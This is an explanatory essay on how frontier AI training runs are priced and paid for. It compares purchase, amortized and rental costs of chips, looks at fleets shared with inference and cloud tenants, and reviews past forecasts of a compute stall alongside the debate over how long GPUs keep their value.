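# How shared chip fleets pay for frontier AI training runs, and what this means for forecasts of a compute stall

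## What a training run uses and who else uses the same chips

A training run, the computation that produces a large AI model, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Several forecasts from before the present investment boom predicted that costs rising this fast would soon exceed what anyone would pay, and that the growth of the largest runs would then stall.

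The cost of a training run depends on whether you count the full price of the hardware or only the value it loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. They estimate the cost of the run at $40 million, counting electricity and the hardware's loss of value. The first figure is twenty times the second because the chips still worked when the run ended and could be used for other jobs. A run that looks unaffordable as a single purchase may therefore be one of several uses of a fleet that exists anyway. If so, forecasters may have used the wrong figures for both the price of the run and the budget available to pay for it.

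### Training, experiments and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training repeatedly compares the predictions with real text, across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions.

Commercial laboratories rarely publish the details of a training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining, the bulk of the work, covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on half the cluster and then 35 days on all of it. Two short stages followed, one on selected text such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The last nine days went to post-training, which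 teaches the text-predicting model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely.

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Even Olmo's final run involved a fair amount of trial and error. In one post-training stage, the Olmo team tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step moves the parameters) side by side for 36 hours, using 256 chips for each. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as a new version.

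Most experimenting happens before the final run. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the large one, so the 56 days of the final run don't include that earlier work. Commercial laboratories do more kinds of work outside the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and whole models that the company never releases. Research compute means all of this plus the final runs.

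Inference means running a trained model. A chatbot performs inference when it answers a customer, and so does a model writing synthetic data for researchers. Training also involves inference, since reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers. This affects the cost, because chips run at a much smaller fraction of their top speed when generating text than when pretraining.

### From operations to dollars

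All of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A cluster is a group of accelerators linked by a network fast enough for them to work together on one computation. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it owns or rents, usually spread over several clusters.

The size of a run is a number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The bill is in dollars. Between the two stands the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Denain and Wu convert one into the other with a formula in general use:

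dollars = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The expression in brackets is the number of useful operations that one chip completes in an hour. Utilization is the share of the chip's theoretical top speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data, memory or other chips.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so pretraining Olmo 3 took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that the Olmo team used, and the team measured a utilization of 41%, so each chip completed about 1.46 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. Pretraining therefore took roughly 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.45 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume.

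The published schedule implies a higher cost than the rule of thumb's $1.45 million. Pretraining took about 977,000 chip-hours, or $1.95 million. The rule of thumb omits a small part of the computation, but most of the gap is time lost to restarts after crashes and other engineering trouble, which the schedule includes. With post-training and evaluation, the 56 days on the full cluster cost $2.75 million. So even at the same price per chip-hour, the estimate depends on whether it counts lost time and the later stages.

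For most commercial models, outsiders have to guess the inputs to a cost estimate. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining, less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, Olmo's pretraining would cost between $1.3 million and $5.9 million. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a small open model, gives some support for the lower utilization in reinforcement learning. It reports utilization well below 10% in post-training and attributes this to text generation, frequent synchronization, evaluation and small batches.

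Chip rental prices also change, so a forecaster could estimate a training run's FLOP exactly and still be far off on its cost in dollars. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip-hour prices then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

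### Four prices for a chip-hour

The formula also doesn't specify which kind of price to use. The purchase cost of a run is the full price of the cluster it runs on. Its amortized cost is the part of the purchase cost that corresponds to the share of the hardware's life the run uses up. The rental price is what a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers in its data centers) charges per chip-hour, which covers hardware, power, upkeep and profit. Opportunity cost is what the chip-hour would have earned in its best other use. For a removal firm that sends its lorry out for a day, the four equivalents are the price of the lorry, one day's wear, the daily rate at a hire company, and the fee from the customer it had to turn away.

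Which of these costs to use depends on the question. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized cost for studying the economics of training and using models over a long period, and purchase cost for judging how much capital a developer must raise and put at risk. A forecast about affordability involves both questions, which is one reason it is easy to get wrong. Opportunity cost is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, because it depends on who else wants the chips.

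### Who else uses the chips

Many other people use the same chips as a training run, starting with those in the same laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers used for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. An Amazon Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100.

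| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents, 90% range) | Source of the chips | Other users of the same owners' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Other cloud customers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company | Google Cloud customers, recommender systems |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | Other cloud customers, Google's own divisions |
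| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly parent company | Recommender systems for advertisements and posts |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly parent company | Anthropic and Google, as tenants from 2026 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company uses it both to serve around a billion users and to do research. The whole Olmo 3 run, including post-training, equals about 47 minutes of such a fleet's work, though Olmo 3 is a small model. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could carry dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. That overstates the room for a new frontier run, since the largest runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, but it shows how far fleet capacity now exceeds the needs of a run that seemed enormous in 2023.

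An AI developer may use more of its fleet for research and development than for serving customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

The same chips also serve users with no interest in frontier models. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies and business users of Google's Gemini models. The other half is split between DeepMind and internal systems, such as the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. Outside analysts estimated that Meta divided its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks the five developers in the table probably used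 less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

A chip owner can train its own models and also rent capacity to a competitor. SpaceX owns two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. In a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), the company describes training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting capacity across both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The agreements run to May 2029, but either party can end them with 90 days' notice.

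Some chips that run a developer's models are not part of its fleet. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and that service may use chips equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI points out that a developer may lack operational control over such chips and so be unable to use them for research. Depending on the contract, the developer can earn revenue from these chips, but it cannot use them for its next training run.

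### Three meanings of "hidden funding"

Many users share the same hardware, so one could say that the other uses fund the training run. This can mean three different things, each with different consequences for a forecast.

A developer can charge a training run for only the share of the hardware's life that it uses. If the Olmo cluster stays useful for five years, the 56-day run takes up about 3% of its life, so spreading the purchase cost evenly would assign about 3% of it to the run. This is sound as long as the cluster does work worth paying for during the other 97%. If nobody wants the cluster after the run, the run has effectively cost the owner the full purchase price, even if the accounts assign it only 3%.

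Or it can mean that the run uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. A company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour has some to spare at four in the morning. The opportunity cost of those chip-hours is close to zero, and a run that could rely on them alone would cost little more than the extra electricity. This works only if the idle hours come in long enough blocks, on chips close enough together, for training to use them, and if no tenant is willing to pay for them.

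The remaining meaning is that profits from other uses pay for the run. The run costs the same, but other customers' spending on subscriptions, advertising or rent covers the bill. This does not require shared chips, since Google could pay for a DeepMind run out of advertising revenue even if the two never used the same machines. Investors' money can also buy chip-hours, and a laboratory that operates at a loss has no profits to put toward training.

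Hardware life and idle time affect the price per chip-hour, while profits affect the budget that a forecaster compares with the total cost. Mixing them up risks counting the same money twice, for instance by treating an idle chip-hour as free and also adding the rent it would have earned to the developer's budget. The three claims therefore need separate tests. Testing the claim about hardware life requires evidence on how long chips stay useful and for what. The claim about idle capacity requires records of how busy fleets are and whether training can fit into the gaps. The claim about profits requires company accounts that show where the money came from.

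## How the stall forecasts priced a run

Whether the forecasters overlooked shared hardware depends on the price they put on a chip-hour and the budget they compared it with. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives both in unusual detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the brief in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lohn and Musser concluded that the largest training runs could keep growing at the previous decade's pace for a few more years at most, because of the expense, the limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating one computation across thousands of processors.

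### From a growth rate to a date

The growth rate came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a blog post that later writers cite as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known results, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and found a 300,000-fold increase. The compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is growth of about 11.5 times per year.

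Lohn and Musser count compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 of them. (Pretraining the small Olmo 3 model took about 12,000.)

To convert this to dollars, they used Google's rental price for its TPU v3 accelerator. At its advertised top speed, a TPU v3 needed about 57 hours to complete one petaFLOPS-day, which cost about $450 in rent. At that rate, GPT-3 would have cost around $1.65 million to train. This figure is deliberately low, since no chip runs at top speed throughout, and they thought a third-party estimate of $4.6 million was probably closer.

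GPT-3 was smaller than the trend predicted. The largest model at the time of its release should have taken 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, and the largest at the end of 2021 just over a million. A run of that size would cost more than $450 million. With the price of compute held constant, the rest is repeated doubling:

cost = $450 million × 2^(months after December 2021 / 3.4)

If US GDP grew by 3% a year from its 2019 level, it would be about $26 trillion in 2026. That is some 58,000 times $450 million, so the cost of training a model would reach it after nearly sixteen doublings, which would take 54 months. By June 2026, training one model would cost more than the United States produces in a year.

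This date depends almost entirely on how fast the compute in a run grows, and cheaper chips hardly change it. The price of renting GPUs in the cloud had been flat since about 2017, so Lohn and Musser took four years as their main estimate of how long compute per dollar would take to double, and two years as the optimistic case. If the compute in a run doubles every 3.4 months and the price of compute halves every four years, the cost of a run still doubles about every 3.7 months and passes US GDP in November 2026. If the price halves every two years, that happens in May 2027. They add in an endnote that even prices halving every year would only delay it until about the end of the decade. The starting price also matters little, since an estimate ten times too high would shift the dates by only eleven months.

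### Every data-center chip for three years

The supply argument uses the same trend and a rough count of the world's chips. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was about 15%, or 75 million a year. Data centers accounted for 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37% of its chips, or 28 million a year, went to data centers. After allowing for other makers, they estimated that roughly 35 million accelerators reached data centers each year.

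If a chip lasts three years, about 105 million would be in service at once. At 163 trillion operations a second each, a speed that Nvidia's A100 had reached in tests, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in three years. The trend reaches that total in December 2025. A model finished then would have needed every accelerator in every data center since the end of 2022. The chip count was probably too high, as the paper acknowledged, because data-center chips cost more than the gaming cards that make up many of Nvidia's sales. But a tenfold error would move the date by only a year.

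This argument doesn't depend on who pays, because the chips a company shares among many uses still can't do more work than all the chips in the world. Its weak point is the assumption that production stays at 35 million chips a year. A reader had raised this point in a comment on *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 essay about the same trend, arguing that manufacturers would build more factories if buyers would pay a great deal for a huge number of processors. That is roughly what happened. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Both rates are well below the old trend's 11.5-fold a year, so the supply argument was right that the trend could not last.

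### A shared price and a single payer

Lohn and Musser's brief priced each run at cloud rental rates rather than charging it for a whole supercomputer. A customer who rents a TPU for 57 hours pays for 57 hours, and Google recovers the rest of the chip's purchase cost from whoever rents it before and after. Lohn and Musser chose cloud prices because cloud providers spread staff, buildings and cooling over many projects and include the cost in the rent. They conceded that buying the chips might save something, but providers had fairly narrow margins and most large AI projects had used the cloud anyway.

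The forecasters treated a training run as a standalone purchase only when they asked who would pay for it. They compared its cost with those of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) and a year of the Apollo program (about $450 billion in today's economy). If the trend continued, the cost of a run would pass these amounts in October 2022, May 2023 and October 2024, respectively. Each was a public project with its own budget and no paying customers. The forecasters thought it improbable that anyone would spend even as much as the Higgs search on one model in the near term, so they expected the trend to break within two to three years.

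Lohn and Musser used the rental price, which assumes that the chips have other customers, but they compared the result with a physics experiment, which leaves out the money those customers bring in. Suppose the $450 million run lasts three months, on chips that stay useful for three years. The run takes up a twelfth of the chips' life, so somebody has to own as much as $5.4 billion worth of them for the run to be available at that rent. A laboratory with no other use for the chips would have to find most of the $5.4 billion, while a company that can keep them busy for the other 33 months needs to find only $450 million for the run.

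The comparison with GDP doesn't have this problem. A country can't spend more than its whole output on a chip fleet, however many users share it, so a trend that leads past US GDP has to break. The choice of payer affects how soon it breaks, and the forecast of two to three years relied on a guess about how much a single project could spend.

### Other forecasters' prices and payers

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had made a similar forecast within two months of OpenAI's post. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecast spending as part of a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the economy. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) collected later warnings for *Fortune*.

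| Forecast | Price basis | Payer and limit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Owner's cost, reduced for other uses of the hardware | One company's research budget ($20 billion) or 1% of US GDP ($200 billion) | Trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years |
| *On AI and Compute*, 2019 | Owner's cost, with hardware spread over several projects | Google's research budget (over $20 billion) | Trend ends in about 2.5 years |
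| Cotra, 2020 | Rental price | Cash and borrowing of a large technology company, up to 1% of GDP | $1 billion run by 2025, $100 billion run by 2040 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Rental price | A scientific megaproject, then US GDP | Trend breaks within two to three years |
| Warnings in Meyer, 2024 | "Hardware cost", basis unstated | Any one company, or 1% of GDP | $140 billion run by 2030, cost above US GDP around the mid-2030s |

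None of these forecasts clearly counts the full purchase price of a cluster as the cost of one run, and Carey explicitly allowed for sharing. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that AlphaGo Zero's development used hardware worth up to $35 million. DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects, so Carey counted only part of it. A second estimate used Google's public price of $6.50 an hour for a TPU, which put the final run at $35 million. Carey guessed that this price was ten times Google's internal cost and so lowered the figure to about $3 million, though such a large markup is hard to reconcile with the narrow margins in Lohn and Musser. Including the earlier experiments brought Carey's estimate to roughly $10 million.

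Amazon and Google each had research and development budgets of around $20 billion, and Carey took that sum as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. With costs rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, the cost of an experiment would go from $10 million to $20 billion in roughly four years, so companies would fall behind the trend in 2022 or early 2023. The US government could keep up for a year or so longer. The ten-year figure also depended on the assumption that specialized chips would make compute a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement.

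A whole research budget is a generous limit, since no company would stop all its other research for one model. It is also the wrong budget to use, because a company that buys chips to serve customers pays for them out of its capital budget and recovers the money from sales. Carey's calculation includes neither capital spending nor sales. The Apollo benchmark also varies, since Carey put the program at about 0.5% of GDP a year and Lohn and Musser put it at 2.2%. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, also expected a slowdown "pretty soon", but did not say what a run would cost or who would pay for it, and relied on Carey for the financial limit.

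A footnote in *On AI and Compute* gives an early estimate of how much sharing hardware saves. It puts the cost of a run about 100 times the size of AlphaGo Zero at $700 million in late 2019, or $2–3 billion "if hardware costs weren't spread across multiple projects". Sharing therefore cuts the estimate by a factor of three or four, which matches the gap between Carey's $10 million and the $35 million of hardware. Even so, the essay compares the result with Google's research budget and predicts that the trend will end by late 2021.

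Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions, which changed who would pay for a run. The money would come from the balance sheets of the largest technology companies. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and such a company might borrow another $100–500 billion against its market value. Cotra priced computing at the rent on an Nvidia V100, about $1 an hour, but later noted that big companies pay a half or a third of that. Cotra also treated the final run as part of a larger project, which would cost two to ten times as much as the run itself because it included salaries, data and smaller experiments.

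These assumptions implied no early stall. Spending on the largest run would double about every six months to reach $1 billion in 2025, then about every two years until it approached 1% of GDP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra came close on both spending and the price of compute but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra's spending forecast used the same kind of price as Lohn and Musser's forecast, which suggests that the price didn't cause Lohn and Musser's error. But Cotra also assumed much slower spending growth after 2025, so this is weak evidence about the effect of who pays by itself.

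Few people at the time expected even this much spending. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about thirty superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Their median answer was $35 million. According to Hadshar, many of them started from current costs and multiplied them modestly, and one team cited the 2018 stall forecast as a reason for caution. Even counting only its amortized cost, GPT-4, released five months after the survey ended, had cost $40 million. Cotra had also become less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, after technology shares fell.

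The warnings in Meyer are harder to classify because the article gives hardware costs without specifying whether they are purchase or amortized costs. The research group Epoch AI had projected a median cost of $140 billion for the largest run in 2030, which its director, Jaime Sevilla, called "a naive extrapolation". Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI had warned that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. In both cases, a single company or country again pays for a single run. Yet the same article mentions reports that Microsoft was considering a $100 billion data center with OpenAI. That sum is close to Epoch AI's projected cost of one run, but the data center could also do many other jobs.

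### OpenAI's argument from inference chips

The sharing argument was published before any of these forecasts. In the 2018 post that started the discussion, OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, though the amortized cost was much lower. It also said that most neural-network compute went to inference, so companies could "repurpose or afford to purchase much larger fleets of chips for training". With enough economic incentive, it said, the trend might continue for several more years.

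This sentence combines two claims. The first is that a company can repurpose chips by moving them from inference to training. The second is that a company with a large inference business can afford a larger fleet because it can raise more money for chips than a laboratory that only trains models. OpenAI gave no figures for either claim and didn't discuss whether chips bought for inference were suitable for training.

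Carey and Garfinkel responded to the post without addressing the point about inference. Lohn and Musser used the same fact to argue the opposite. In an endnote, they cited Nvidia's claim that inference accounts for 80–90% of the compute in AI applications as a reason to think their own forecast too optimistic, because inference adds to the total cost of a model and competes with training for scarce chips. They also thought that many data-center accelerators were better suited to low-power inference than to training.

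Both readings can be right under different conditions. If the number of chips is fixed, each chip used to serve customers is unavailable for training. But if manufacturers can expand production and customers pay more than it costs to serve them, inference helps pay for a larger fleet. Forecasters in 2018 had little evidence that customers would ever pay on that scale. In either case, repurposing inference chips can raise training compute only once. If inference used 80–90% of all compute, moving all of it to training would increase training compute five- to tenfold, which is less than a year's growth on the old trend.

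If spending on the largest run grew tenfold a year, it would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years. OpenAI's post put the world's annual hardware budget at $1 trillion, though it called absolute limits "far away".

### Slower growth without a stall

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that growth of 11.5-fold a year would not continue.

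The slowdown probably had little to do with money, because it came when even the largest runs were still small expenses. The largest run in Carey's analysis, from just before the slowdown, cost about $10 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of any megaproject. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Keynote on Building Scalable AI Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI gave a different explanation at a chip-industry conference in 2024. The company said compute grew six- to sevenfold a year before 2018 and fourfold a year since, because developers had by then made the easy gains. The growth rate may not have changed at all. Meyer describes a 2022 study, led by Sevilla, that found compute doubling about every six months since deep learning took off in the early 2010s. On that evidence, OpenAI's original estimate was too high from the start.

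Lohn and Musser thought the slowdown might already have begun, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted and Nvidia's plan for a trillion-parameter model was a year behind. They expected growth to taper off rather than stop, with further progress coming mostly from better algorithms and more specialized models. They advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

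Developers kept increasing their spending instead. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues found for the period since 2016. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, slightly faster than in Lohn and Musser's optimistic case, but most of the growth in compute still came from larger budgets.

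The leading models' training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. On the old trend, it would have grown about 1.2 million-fold, or 120 times as much. The error from assuming the old growth rate is much larger than the twentyfold gap between GPT-4's purchase cost and its amortized cost.

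## Three prices for the same run: buying, depreciating and renting

The twentyfold gap between the cost of buying GPT-4's training chips and the amortized cost of the run comes from Cottier and colleagues' 2024 cost model. They also used the model to estimate what renting the chips for a run would have cost.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues estimate the price of a cluster from the price of its GPUs. They multiply the GPU price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server (processors, memory, the links between neighbouring chips and the maker's markup), then by 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers. An Nvidia A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and by this method each A100 in a working cluster cost about $31,000. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the purchase cost, excluding the building and the interest on any loan.

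The amortized cost depends on how fast the cluster loses value. Cottier and colleagues tie this to progress in chips. The computing power that a dollar buys had been growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. Work that needed $100 of hardware last year therefore needs about $72 of new hardware today, so they write down the old hardware by 28% a year:

value at start of run = purchase cost × 0.72^(years since the chip became available)

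amortized hardware cost = value at start of run × length of run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is the same depreciation rate, converted for use over short periods by multiplying 0.14 by the natural logarithm of 10. If a three-month run uses chips that became available two years earlier, the chips start the run at 52% of their purchase price and lose 8% of that value during it, so the run costs about 4% of the purchase price. For GPT-4 the share was 5%, including electricity.

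The electricity estimate multiplies the hardware's rated power by the fraction it draws on average (75% for GPUs, 43% for TPUs), adds 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution, and applies the industrial electricity price. Energy averages 9% of the total cost, compared with 44% for the accelerators, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network.

The rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a cloud provider's hourly price per chip. Even for a run of a few weeks, Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers could be well below list prices. The rental estimates are about twice the amortized ones on average. At that ratio, training GPT-4 on rented chips would have cost around $80 million.

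Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, has an amortized cost of $30 million, but this figure is less certain than the GPU-based estimates. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what one costs the company. They chose about $5,200 for a TPU v4, between a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for. The gap between owning and renting is probably wider than average for Gemini, since a cloud customer also pays Google's markup. The GPU-based estimates are uncertain too. The 90% range for an amortized cost is 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

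Two models with published costs allow a rough check of the rental and amortized methods. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the final run's share of the grant comes to about $1.2 million, between an amortized estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. The amortized estimate is too low in both cases, as expected from a method that leaves out buildings, maintenance and data-center staff. However, two small academic-style projects are weak evidence of what a large company pays.

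### A $4 billion cluster

Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and uses them for a three-month training run. The purchase cost is $4 billion.

If the cluster lasts four years and the company spreads the cost evenly, as most company accounts do, the three-month run takes up one sixteenth of the cluster's life and costs $250 million before energy. Electricity adds about $18 million, at one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A tenant who rented the same cluster at $2 per chip-hour would pay $438 million for 219 million chip-hours. The difference of about $170 million covers the provider's profit and its other costs, including hours when the chips have no tenant.

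The amortized figure moves with two assumptions, the life of the hardware and the length of the run:

| Basis | One-month run | Three-month run | Six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized, two-year life | $167 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Amortized, four-year life | $83 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| Amortized, six-year life | $56 million | $167 million | $333 million |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $146 million | $438 million | $876 million |
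| Purchase | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |

If a chip lasts only two years, owning it costs more than renting it. A provider that charges $2 an hour needs about 2.3 years of uninterrupted rent to recover $40,000, before paying for power or staff. Providers that charge this price are therefore betting that their chips will last much longer than two years.

Spreading the cost evenly also charges the same amount for the first three months of a chip's life as for the last three. Under Cottier and colleagues' declining schedule, the run would cost $310 million on a brand-new cluster and $162 million on the same cluster two years later. Zeoli (2026) likewise argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that a GPU earns most of its money early and that no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects this. One sixteenth is therefore too small a share when a developer trains its largest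 model on the newest chips, because the run uses their most valuable months.

### How long a chip keeps its value

Chips rarely wear out within the periods under dispute. Zeoli cites replacement records from Delta, an American research cluster, where 448 A100s ran for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Staff replaced six cards in total, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. An often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's report on training Llama 3, but Meta was counting interruptions to the job, most of which a restart fixes. Google Cloud's last P100s still worked when it switched them off in September 2026, nine years after it began offering the chip.

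Competition from better chips shortens a chip's useful life. Epoch AI puts the doubling time of recent chips' performance per dollar at 1.7 years, or growth of 49% a year, compared with 38% in the cost model. At 49%, equivalent hardware gets about a third cheaper each year, and the three-month run on a new $4 billion cluster would cost $380 million instead of $310 million. Progress is also uneven. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an owner's loss depends heavily on when the next generation arrives.

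In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who had foreseen the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta (Roytburg, 2025, *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*). Companies had stretched their schedules from about three years to as many as six. Meta, which had used four to five years, moved some of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025. Amazon shortened the depreciation period for some of its servers that same year, according to the National Law Review.

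Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg quotes, went further than Burry and put a new GPU's economic life at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. *The Economist* calculated that a three-year depreciation schedule would reduce the annual pre-tax profits of five large companies by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year schedule would double that reduction.

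The defenders pointed to old chips that still earned money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said it had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price as soon as the first contract ended. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported that CoreWeave had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the A100's economic life at close to ten years, according to Longport's *A belated slap in the face is still a slap in the face*.

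Nvidia and CoreWeave profit from the belief that chips last, and some of the critics would profit if technology shares fell. Rents are better evidence than either side's statements, because tenants pay them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing time, reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although Blackwell chips were available. Some tenants renewed contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before. By September 2026, when the H100 had been on the market for four years, it rented for $3.28 an hour on one trading platform, 22% more than a month earlier, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. This rent was half that of a B200, a Blackwell chip.

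Older hardware did worse. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks the prices that 75 providers post. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians are rough because the listings change from month to month, but they suggest that the shortage raised rents for the 2020 to 2023 chips and did not stop rents for the oldest chips from falling.

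These rents are hard to reconcile with a life of one to three years, at least for the A100 and the H100. Whether chips bought in 2026 will last six years is a separate question. Jarc argues that demand for older chips holds up only because a few companies use investors' money to sell computing below cost. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents to fast-growing use of AI agents and to a jump in memory prices that delayed new servers. Both supply and demand could shift. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cautions that used-chip prices and rents swing with shortages and gluts, and that an old chip that still works doesn't prove the accounting right. A chip can still run profitably even if its owner would struggle to justify buying it again at the original price.

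Rajgopal distinguishes several ways of valuing a chip, two of which explain much of the disagreement. Replacement value is what it would cost today to buy the same computing capability, and it falls whenever better chips appear. Cottier and colleagues use replacement value to calculate depreciation. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for the old chip now. The two values normally fall together, but when new chips are sold out, buyers can't get the cheaper replacement, so the old chip keeps its price.

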